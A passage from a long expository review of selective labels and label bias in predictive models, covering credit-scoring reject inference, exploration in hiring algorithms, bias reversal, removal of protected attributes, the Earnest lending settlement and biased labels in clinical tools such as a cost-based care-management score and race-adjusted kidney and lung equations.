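Crook and Banasik had similar data two decades earlier, from a British lender that occasionally accepted nearly everyone and absorbed the losses to learn about the people it would normally refuse. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used records of 12,208 such applicants from 1997. About 35% went bad, meaning that the lender sent their accounts for debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also supplied the decision it would normally have made on each applicant.

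Selective labels barely affected the ranking of applicants. A model trained only on people the lender would normally have approved had an AUC of 0.782 on all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model trained on everyone. Reweighting lowered the first model's AUC to 0.777. The lender normally approved about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those went bad, so the approved cases included many bad borrowers for the model to learn from.

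Crook and Banasik then simulated a much stricter lender. They built an approval model from the Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones. A scorecard trained on only the best-ranked fifth had an AUC of 0.865 when they tested it on similar people, but 0.782 on all applicants. Training on everyone gave 0.805. Learning from approved applicants alone would have lowered the strict lender's AUC by 0.023, and the lender would have overestimated its scorecard's AUC by 0.083.

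The gap in accuracy was even wider. The scorecard correctly classified 89% of approved applicants but only 70% of all applicants, and calling every applicant good would have been right 67% of the time. Most of the recoverable loss came from a badly placed cut-off. In the 2007 study, training on all applicants would have raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and Banasik and Crook could gain 2.4 of those points just by adjusting the cut-off to the true bad rate among all applicants.

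Reweighting made the strict lender's model worse, lowering its AUC on all applicants from 0.782 to 0.736 in the 2007 version of the test. Banasik and Crook traced this to the very large weights given to a few people. At the bottom of the approval ranking, 37 approved applicants were weighted to represent 4,641 people, nearly all of whom had been refused. Only 6 of the 37 (16%) went bad, compared with 39% of refused applicants overall. Heckman-type models neither helped nor hurt, because the error terms for approval and default were almost uncorrelated.

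Kozodoi and colleagues may have found more room for improvement because Monedo's applicants were much riskier than the British lender's, its approval rate was lower and its files had 2,409 features, compared with 46 in the British files. Still, the studies agree that refusals distort a lender's estimate of how well its scorecard works more than they distort the scorecard's ranking of applicants. The effect on forecasts may be widespread. In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia used nationally representative credit bureau records and found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy.

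### Each scorecard learns from the last one's approvals

As repayment data accumulate, lenders can retrain their scorecards to correct mistaken approvals, which show up as defaults, but not mistaken refusals, because they do not see whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a lender approves any group of applicants whose estimated default rate is at most 20%, and has records of 20 past loans for each group. A group with a true default rate of 10% will, by bad luck, have five or more defaults among its 20 loans about 4% of the time. The lender then estimates a rate of at least 25% and stops lending to the group. It gets no new records for the group, so every later scorecard gives the same estimate and the lender keeps refusing the same people. A group with a true rate of 30% will look acceptable about 24% of the time, but the lender keeps lending to it and soon discovers the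 mistake. Over many rounds of retraining, the errors that survive are mostly unjustified refusals.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this loop formally, with a decision-maker who repeatedly deploys a model and sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In one of its examples, a range of possible models would accept only people with a certain feature, all of whom have the same outcome. Retraining on those people reveals nothing about the rest. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the scorecard improved over the 500 rounds as its training data grew, but it never performed as well as the one trained on everybody.

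Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem or even look better because of it. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) simulated a lender that deliberately approves some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The lender should do this if it is judged by the quality of its refusals, but never if it is judged by accuracy. In the simulations, approving 2 to 5% of these applicants was enough to find out how serious the loop was, at almost no cost.

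### Hiring as exploration

An employer faces the same loop because it learns only about the applicants it interviews. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) treats this as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with several machines must divide plays between the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) and others that might be better (exploration).

Li and colleagues compared recruiters at a large American company with two algorithms, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and only about a tenth of those interviewed were hired. The first algorithm was an ordinary supervised model that picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants both had a 20%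 estimated chance of being hired, but the company had interviewed hundreds of people like the first and only a handful like the second, this algorithm would choose the second. Each new outcome reduces the uncertainty, so the bonus shrinks and a group keeps getting interviews only if its members do well.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
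|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The supervised model more than halved their share of interviews, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it without being instructed to pursue diversity. The exploring algorithm's hire rate was 5 percentage points lower than the supervised model's, but both were far higher than the recruiters'.

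These are estimates from old records, because the company never used either algorithm to choose interviewees. They also have a selective labels problem, since Li and colleagues had no outcome for anyone an algorithm chose but the recruiters had rejected. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates in the table by reweighting applicants who did get interviews, the method that failed for Banasik and Crook's strict lender. The method is safer here in one respect, because the recruiters never met applicants and saw little that was not in the data. The researchers also tested whether recruiters could spot promising people in ways the data did not capture. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so if recruiters could do this, the strictest ones should have chosen better interviewees than the lenient ones, but they did not.

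A more basic limitation is that "hired" mostly records the company's own later decision. An algorithm that explores can find that people from an unfamiliar background do well in interviews, but if interviewers are prejudiced against them, it will learn the prejudice. For the few employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores seemed to predict success on the job better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters, though this evidence is thin.

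### Who pays for exploration

A wasted interview costs some staff time, whereas a bad loan costs part of the money lent. In Kozodoi and colleagues' profit formula, a loan of size $A$ at interest rate $i$, with default probability $p$ and a share $\ell$ lost on default, earns on average

$$A\big[(1+i)(1-p\,\ell)-1\big].$$

With their figures of a $375 loan, 17.33% interest and half the money lost on default, a lender breaks even when about 30% of borrowers default. At the 66% default rate in Monedo's random sample, it loses about $80 a loan, or $158,000 on 1,967 loans. If what the lender learned from the sample added $3 to the profit on each later loan, it would need about 53,000 more loans to recover the loss. At $21 a loan, it would need about 7,500.

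A smaller experiment may be enough. Banasik and Crook's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from knowing the overall bad rate, and 400 random approvals would estimate this to within about 5 percentage points and cost about $32,000. However, the lender would learn little about any particular group from a sample of that size, so the experiment would do less to help people it had wrongly refused get credit.

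Random approval also harms some borrowers. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models lending by assuming that repayment raises a person's credit score, default lowers it and refusal leaves it unchanged. A loan would then be expected to lower the score of an applicant with a 66% chance of default, unless repaying would raise it almost twice as much as defaulting would lower it. But a third of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers did repay, and future applicants like them could benefit from what the lender learned.

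A lender could reduce the harm by keeping exploratory loans small and by choosing borrowers as Li and colleagues' algorithm does, lending to people about whom it knows little and still refusing those whose high risk is well established. But the resulting sample would not represent all applicants, so the lender could not use it directly to audit the whole scorecard, as it could with random approvals.

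## When biased decisions produce a biased model, and when they do not

Lenders' refusals leave gaps in their records, and some of those refusals may also have been prejudiced. People often summarize the danger as "bias in, bias out". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) follows Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in distinguishing between systems that learn from biased data and those that learn from a biased sample, and concludes that both will reproduce the bias. It uses St George's as its example.

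The argument has three premises:

- Past decisions were biased against a group.
- Developers train a model to reproduce those decisions.
- The model's inputs reveal who belongs to the group, either directly or through features that correlate with membership.

If all of these are true, a model that fits its training data well will treat the group much as the earlier decision-makers did. All of them were true at St George's, but one or more may be false in other cases.

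### Checking whether the decisions were biased

Unequal approval rates do not prove that decisions were biased, because one group's applicants may have been better qualified. Researchers therefore use correspondence experiments, in which they present two versions of an application that differ only in signs of group membership. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites an early example in which job applicants named Lakisha or Jamal got fewer callbacks from employers than applicants named Emily or Greg with otherwise identical applications. Collier's test at St George's was an informal experiment of the same kind.

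A model can be biased even if the decisions it was trained on were not. Amazon once built a hiring program that penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is prejudice in the company's hiring records, but Isley and colleagues point to another possible cause. If a model lacks data on a relevant qualification that differs between men and women, it will use signs of gender as a stand-in.

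They found what looks like this effect in 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. A model trained on the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, rated the female version of an application about 0.6 points above the male version, though the estimate is imprecise. The model had apparently acquired a bias that the officers did not have, since their scores for men and women did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for 396 criteria that the officers considered important.

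### Learning outcomes from a biased selection

Developers sometimes train a model to predict outcomes instead of decisions. Earlier decisions still affect such a model through selective labels, but they can bias it in the opposite direction. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the decision-maker was against a group, the more the model favours that group, which they call "bias reversal".

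Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical files. From an interview that leaves no record, a loan officer can tell that 40 people in each group are strong (95% of them would repay), 40 are middling (80%) and 20 are weak (50%). Overall, 80% of each group would repay. The officer approves anyone in group A with at least a 75% chance of repaying, but demands 90% from group B. So 80 people in group A get loans and 70 of them repay, while 40 people in group B get loans and 38 repay. A new model would learn different things from these records depending on its target:

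| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 87.5% | 95% |
| Approval | All applicants | 80% | 40% |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 70% | 38% |

The officer was harsher to group B, yet a model trained to predict repayment among approved applicants rates group B as safer. If the lender required a 90% chance of repayment, this model would approve everyone in group B and nobody in group A. The model inherits the officer's bias when that bias affects the labels. This happens if the label is the officer's decision, or if the lender includes refused applicants and counts them all as failures, the practice that produced the worst scorecards in the Monedo study.

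The general proof is short. Let $\mu$ be the true repayment rate among people in a group with a given file. Let $u$ be the amount by which the officer's private information raises or lowers one person's chance of repaying, and let $t$ be the lowest $u$ that the officer will accept from that group. A model trained on approved applicants then estimates

$$\mu + \mathbb{E}[\,u \mid u \ge t\,].$$

Raising the bar $t$ can increase the second term but never decrease it. In the example, the second term is 7.5 percentage points for group A and 15 for group B.

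Police officers who are prejudiced against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so a smaller share of those searches finds contraband. A model trained on the search results then rates Black pedestrians as less risky than it would if the officers were not prejudiced. Rambachan and Roth simulated this with records of New York's stop-and-frisk program from 2008 to 2013. They started with people whom officers had searched and discarded the searches with the lowest predicted chance of finding contraband, using different cut-offs by race to imitate more or less prejudiced police. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models, to represent information that officers have but a model does not.

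As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on the results of searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained to predict who would be searched, and models trained on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black people in that half. Because the prejudice was artificial, the simulation confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data but not that it is common.

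Bias reversal does not make a model accurate. In the lending example, the model overestimates both groups, especially group B, so some of the extra loans to group B would go to people who could not repay them. The theorem also compares a model only with the same model trained on less prejudiced decisions, so it does not establish whether either is fair. It also implies that leniency toward a group can lower the model's rating of that group. If the officer had approved everyone in group B, 80% would have repaid, and the model would have rated group B below group A.

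Whether the bias reverses also depends on the kind of prejudice. The officer in the example judges both groups well, using information the model lacks, but holds one of them to a higher standard. Suppose the officer instead ignored group B's interviews and approved 40 of its members at random. About 80% of them would repay, compared with 87.5% of the approved applicants in group A, so a model trained on repayments would favour group A. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotyping, or noisier judgments about one group, may lead to different conclusions. They also assume that outcomes are recorded accurately, which would not hold if, for example, police officers fabricated evidence.

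The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study do not seem to have had useful private information, so holding Black and Hispanic applicants to a higher standard would probably not have made the successful ones look unusually good. The supervised model did reduce Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews, although it increased women's share. A direct test of the theorem would instead compare models trained on the decisions of more and less prejudiced recruiters.

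### Inconsistent decisions as accidental experiments

Inconsistent decisions can help a model that learns from outcomes, because they provide outcome data on people whom a consistently prejudiced decision-maker would never have chosen. Cowgill (2019) built a mathematical model of hiring around this idea in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*. Recruiters choose between two types of candidate to interview. The better type passes the interview with probability $p_1$ and the weaker type with a lower probability $p_0$, but the recruiters are prejudiced in favour of the weaker type. Moods and other chance factors sometimes outweigh this prejudice, so the recruiters choose the better type a fraction $q$ of the time, which Cowgill assumes is at most half.

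The company's records give candidates a 1 if they had an interview and passed, and a 0 otherwise. An algorithm trained on these labels gives the better type a score of $q p_1$ and the weaker type a score of $(1-q)p_0$. It therefore prefers the better type only if

$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}.$$

If $p_1$ is 0.6 and $p_0$ is 0.3, the threshold is one third. When recruiters choose the better type 40% of the time, the scores are 0.24 and 0.18, so the algorithm always chooses the better type and the pass rate rises from 42% to 60%. When they choose it 20% of the time, the scores are 0.12 and 0.24, so the algorithm always chooses the weaker type. The pass rate then falls from 36% to 30%, because recruiters sometimes chose the better type by accident and the algorithm never does. Smaller differences in quality are harder to discover. If $p_1$ were 0.35, recruiters would have to choose the better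 type at least 46% of the time for the algorithm to favor it.

Cowgill's label counts people without interviews as failures, and Rambachan and Roth found that models trained on this label inherit bias. The results are compatible because Cowgill compares the algorithm with the recruiters, whereas Rambachan and Roth compare algorithms trained on more and less prejudiced decisions. An algorithm can inherit some prejudice and still be less prejudiced than the people it learned from. With $q$ at 40%, Cowgill's algorithm treats the better type as 1.33 times as likely to succeed, when the true ratio is 2. The company could avoid this distortion by recording who had interviews and training only on those people. Because the accidents in Cowgill's model have nothing to do with candidates' quality, the company could estimate $p_1$ and $p_0$ directly from enough of those records, even if recruiters rarely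 chose the better type.

Agreement with past decisions is a misleading measure here, as it was at St George's. If recruiters are perfectly consistent in their prejudice, an algorithm trained on their decisions will match them exactly. When an algorithm corrects the prejudice, the recruiters would have made the same choice at most half the time. Cowgill adds that experts' decisions may be poor training data if experts are more consistent than other people and just as prejudiced.

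Inconsistency among recruiters also cannot correct for prejudice among the interviewers, whose decisions are the outcomes the algorithm learns from. If the interviewers in the example failed half of the candidates of the better type who deserved to pass, both types would pass 30% of the time. The algorithm would then not learn to favor the better type, even if recruiters chose candidates at random.

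*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on its past applications to predict which applicants would receive offers. The algorithm gave roughly 800 of about 40,000 new applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. About half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the others went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

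Candidates whom the algorithm chose and the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews than candidates whom both chose. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and people without referrals. The largest gains came from candidates whom screeners were unlikely to choose but had treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the study covered one job at one company, and the draft leaves some comparison figures blank. The result for racial minorities is also the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for their supervised model, so training on interview outcomes does not reliably help or harm minority applicants.

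### Removing the protected attribute

Developers sometimes try to prevent discrimination by deleting race or gender from a model's inputs, but this leaves the biased labels unchanged. Suppose past assessors scored 100 men and 100 women who were equally good, but took 2 points off every woman's score. The files do not state gender, but 40 of the women mention a women's organisation. A model trained on the old scores takes 2 points off those 40 files. The other 160 files belong to 60 women and 100 men, so the model takes their average penalty, 0.75 points, off each of them. Women then lose 1.25 points on average and men lose 0.75, so a quarter of the original 2-point gap remains because of a single clue.

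Single clues are often weak. In *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction*, Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) describe a correlation of 0.2 as fairly common in organisational psychology and 0.8 as very rare. But a model can combine many clues. Isley and colleagues represented each application to the master's program as about 1,000 numbers, mostly by running its text through a general-purpose language tool, and left out the applicant's stated gender. A simple model could still recover gender from the text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996.

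The researchers then changed the officers' scores, raising men's and lowering women's by $b$ points on average, and trained models on the result. They proved that when label bias depends only on gender, an ideal model would rate the male version of an application above the female version by

$$\text{gap} = \text{gap}_0 + 2b\,(\pi_m - \pi_f).$$

Here $\text{gap}_0$ is the gap that would exist without the added bias, and $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ are the average probabilities, given the model's inputs, that the male and female versions come from a man. The estimated difference between $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ was 0.91, so a model would pass on about 91% of the bias in the labels. When $b$ was 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

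Isley and colleagues also removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the text. The AUC for predicting gender fell only to 0.813, so models could still reproduce part of the bias through subtler clues. A correspondence experiment that changed the same signs would detect no bias, because removing them makes the male and female versions of each application identical. Removing the attribute can thus hide a bias from a standard test without eliminating it. Organisations that do not record group membership cannot directly compare their approval rates across groups.

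Choosing the inputs worked better than deleting some of them. A language model scored each application on the 396 criteria, and a second model learned only from those scores and a few structured facts such as test results. The second model's ratings showed almost no gender gap, and the class it selected had the highest original scores of any method tested. Compared with models that used the full text, it predicted the biased scores less accurately but the original scores more accurately. A developer who tested only against the biased records would therefore have rejected the better model.

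A model can learn a bias even from carefully chosen inputs. When the researchers simulated assessors who favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the favouritism grew. The model could learn this preference because those subjects were among its criteria. It still showed no bias in a correspondence experiment, because changing an applicant's name does not change the applicant's degree.

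If the labels are outcomes, deleting the attribute has less predictable effects. Rambachan and Roth show that the deletion does not affect bias reversal if the remaining features completely reveal group membership. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between groups can move in either direction.

### The Earnest settlement

All three premises come up in the case of Earnest, a student lender that settled with Massachusetts. The attorney general's office announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest denied breaking state or federal law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

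In 2015, Earnest launched a product for refinancing student loans. Its written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, underwriters could overrule the models on prices as well as approvals, and the company had no set practice for recording these decisions. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases.

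The refinancing model was at first a scorecard, for which people chose variables and weights that they expected to predict default. Until September 2017 it included the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average default rate at each college. Applicants could therefore get a worse score because other students from their college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

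In 2019 Earnest began offering new student loans. A lender has no repayment records for a product it has just launched, so it may be tempted to use its decisions on an older product instead. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's new model replicated its refinancing decisions, and linked this allegation to both the overrides and the default-rate variable. If the allegation is correct, the underwriters' inconsistency could have done little to correct their biases, because a model that copies decisions does not learn which of them turned out well. Deleting the default rate from the new model's inputs might not have removed its influence either, since other details of an applicant's education could have served as proxies. The settlement gives no approval rates for the new product, so it does not show how much bias, if any, the model inherited.

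Earnest agreed to test its underwriting models for fair lending every year and to define events that would require extra tests, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of its models that covers their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must also document underwriters' discretionary decisions and keep those records for at least four years.

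The settlement bans the Cohort Default Rate and school rank as inputs. It also requires Earnest to ensure that its models do not replicate a rule the company used until June 2023, which automatically refused non-citizens without a green card. This requirement is broader than an input ban, because a model trained on the old refusals might replicate the rule even without immigration status as an input.

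## Inherited definitions of the goal: labels in clinical tools

Hospitals often cannot train a model on what they want to know, as a lender can with repayments, because nobody records how much care a patient needs. They record diagnoses, bills and doctors' opinions, and a developer has to choose one of these as the label. The model may then predict the label very accurately and still misjudge how much care patients need, because the label reflects how the hospital measured them or how much it spent on them.

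Let $Y$ be the true quantity, such as the cost of the care a patient needs, and let $Y'$ be the label. For a patient in group $g$,

$$Y' = Y + \delta_g + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages out to zero and $\delta_g$ is an error shared by the whole group. Label bias is a systematic error of this kind. Training a model to minimise its squared error on the labels moves its prediction for a patient with features $x$ towards

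$$\mathbb{E}[Y' \mid x, g] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, g] + \delta_g.$$

More data removes the effect of $\varepsilon$ but not of $\delta_g$, just as it doesn't remove the error that assessors share. If patients in some group need $10,000 of care a year but receive $8,000 on average, a larger dataset brings the model's estimate closer to $8,000, so the model will almost certainly underestimate their need.

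Petersen, Holm and colleagues point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) that random and systematic label errors also have opposite effects on testing. Random errors can make a good model look worse than it is, because the test counts some of its correct answers as mistakes. Systematic errors in both the training and test labels hide a model's faults when the two sets share the same errors, as they did at St George's.

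### A score that predicted cost

American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

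At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Yet the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

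Both results were possible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This is the gap between the two groups' values of $\delta_g$. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis.

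The researchers estimated the effect on admissions to the program with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score probably couldn't achieve as large an increase, because the simulation used information on how ill patients turned out to be.

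In a more realistic test, the researchers changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
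| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its label measured. Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, but a developer who judged the models by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the total-cost model.

Doctors' discretion did little to correct the score. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

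The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

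The original label, cost, had some justification, because the program aims partly to save money and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used tools judged them all by how well they predicted cost. But care-management programs mostly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase some kinds of spending. The new label, a count of recorded conditions, is also imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients are underdiagnosed, the count still understates their need.

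### Learning from the patient instead of the radiologist

Many medical systems learn from labels based on specialists' judgments instead of bills. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, warn that such labels may carry over clinicians' cognitive biases or substandard care.

Radiologists usually grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Obermeyer explains in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies examined coal miners in Lancashire and did not mention their race or sex. Black patients report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale may miss some of the damage. A model trained to match radiologists' grades could not help to decide between these explanations, because it would also miss any damage the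 scale misses.

Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 other people. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees with the same radiographic grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of the original gap. Among knees with the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's predictions explained 43%.

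The network might have achieved this by recognising a patient's race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) notes that some AI models can predict race from chest X-rays in which people see no sign of it. If the network had also learned that Black patients report more pain, its predictions would explain part of the gap even if it had found no damage. The researchers showed that it still predicted pain within each racial group, so it cannot have learned only race. A version trained without any Black patients provides stronger evidence. It could not have learned how much pain Black patients report, but it still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but more diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average, either because they had learned what damage looks like in a wider range of knees or because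 they had partly learned race.

The choice of measure could affect treatment, since patients with worse grades are more likely to get knee replacements. The researchers counted knees with both severe pain and severe disease as candidates for surgery. Replacing the grade with the network's measure raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. However, the researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions and could not tell which features of the knee the network relied on. The network's measure explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

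Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because stress and other influences outside the knee can affect it. But a network given only X-rays can't learn the effects of those influences unless they are associated with something visible in the image. Restricting the inputs therefore kept the model from learning some of the errors in its label.

### When more information makes a model worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, assuming that training will filter out the ones that do not help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that extra inputs can make a model's predictions worse when the label is biased.

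The main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and for a quarter elsewhere. Two people, one from that neighbourhood and one from elsewhere, each have two past arrests. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If people's behaviour tends to move halfway back towards an average of six offences, we should expect five further offences from the first person and seven from the second, which would lead to 2.5 further arrests for the first and 1.75 for the second.

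A model that uses only past arrests rates these two people equally. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrests, but the model then rates the first person as the greater risk, even though the second will probably commit more offences. Past arrests depend on both behaviour and policing, so among people with the same number of arrests, those who were policed more heavily have probably committed fewer offences.

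Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $X$ be the basic inputs, $Z$ the extra ones, and $\hat Y$ the ideal prediction of the label from both. Adding $Z$ changes the average squared error, measured against the truth $Y$, by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y \mid X)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y, Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the extra inputs move the predictions, and it is never negative. The second depends on whether they move the predictions towards the truth. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random error, the covariance equals the variance, so the extra inputs cannot make the predictions less accurate. If they move the predictions in the wrong direction, they always reduce accuracy. Even when the direction is right, they improve accuracy only if the covariance is more than half the variance.

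The researchers then used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data to train two models to predict medical costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients. This is probably because, among people with the same recorded illnesses, high past spending partly reflects good access to care, which predicts high future spending better than it predicts illness.

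To apply this result, developers need to know how an input relates to the true outcome, which they usually do not observe. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated reoffending for 25,918 real felony arrests, leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be large enough to choose the inputs even if it is too small to train a model.

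### Race in older formulas

Doctors have argued about race more than any other input. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, and many are simple formulas that experts wrote long before hospitals adopted machine learning. A system trained on the results of such a formula would inherit its treatment of race.

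The best-known example is an equation that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. The first widely used version, published in 1999, included a term for Black patients. Its developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception. The adjustment raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, and *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* links it to delays in diagnosis and in eligibility for transplants. If a clinic referred patients for transplants when their estimate fell to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted estimate of 21 and had to wait. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, reports that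 a 2021 consensus statement recommended equations without race because race is a social category, not a biological variable.

Lung tests raise a related problem. Doctors compare each result with what is normal for similar people, and race-specific standards define normal as what is usual in the patient's racial group. If pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of many people in that group, the damage becomes part of the standard. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that low lung function has similar implications for mortality across races, and that adjusting for race does not improve predictions of clinical events. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023. By May 2026, medical societies had also removed race from formulas for kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal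 birth after a caesarean.

Some specialists object to the change in lung tests. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the adjustments have a racist history but questions whether medicine is ready to ignore ancestry-related differences in lung function. The choice of equation affects many diagnoses. In records of about 9,000 patients, *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* found that the two kinds of equation gave different answers for 13% of Black patients on whether their results fitted a restrictive pattern, in which the lungs hold too little air.

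Another argument for keeping race is that other inputs may be less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined this in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history raised white participants' odds of cancer by 74% but made no difference to Black participants' odds, probably because many Black participants with affected relatives did not know those relatives had had the disease. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found similar gaps in the medical records of two large US health systems.

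A model without race treated a blank family history as equal evidence of low risk for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race, and allowing family history to count differently by race, corrected both errors. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so removing race from such a model could reduce the number of Black patients offered screening.

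Poor records probably explain only a small part of that shift. Among people with no reported family history, the adjusted model gave Black participants 38% higher odds of cancer. If a tenth of them had an unreported family history that raised their risk by 80%, the group's average risk would rise by only 8%. Zink and colleagues suggest that differences in screening, access to care and environment also contribute, so race was a proxy for several things the model did not measure.

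Including race helps when the label is sound but an input is less reliable for one group, because the model can then correct for that input. If the label itself is biased against a group, as medical costs were, including race lets the model reproduce that bias more exactly. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for race may not help in this case.

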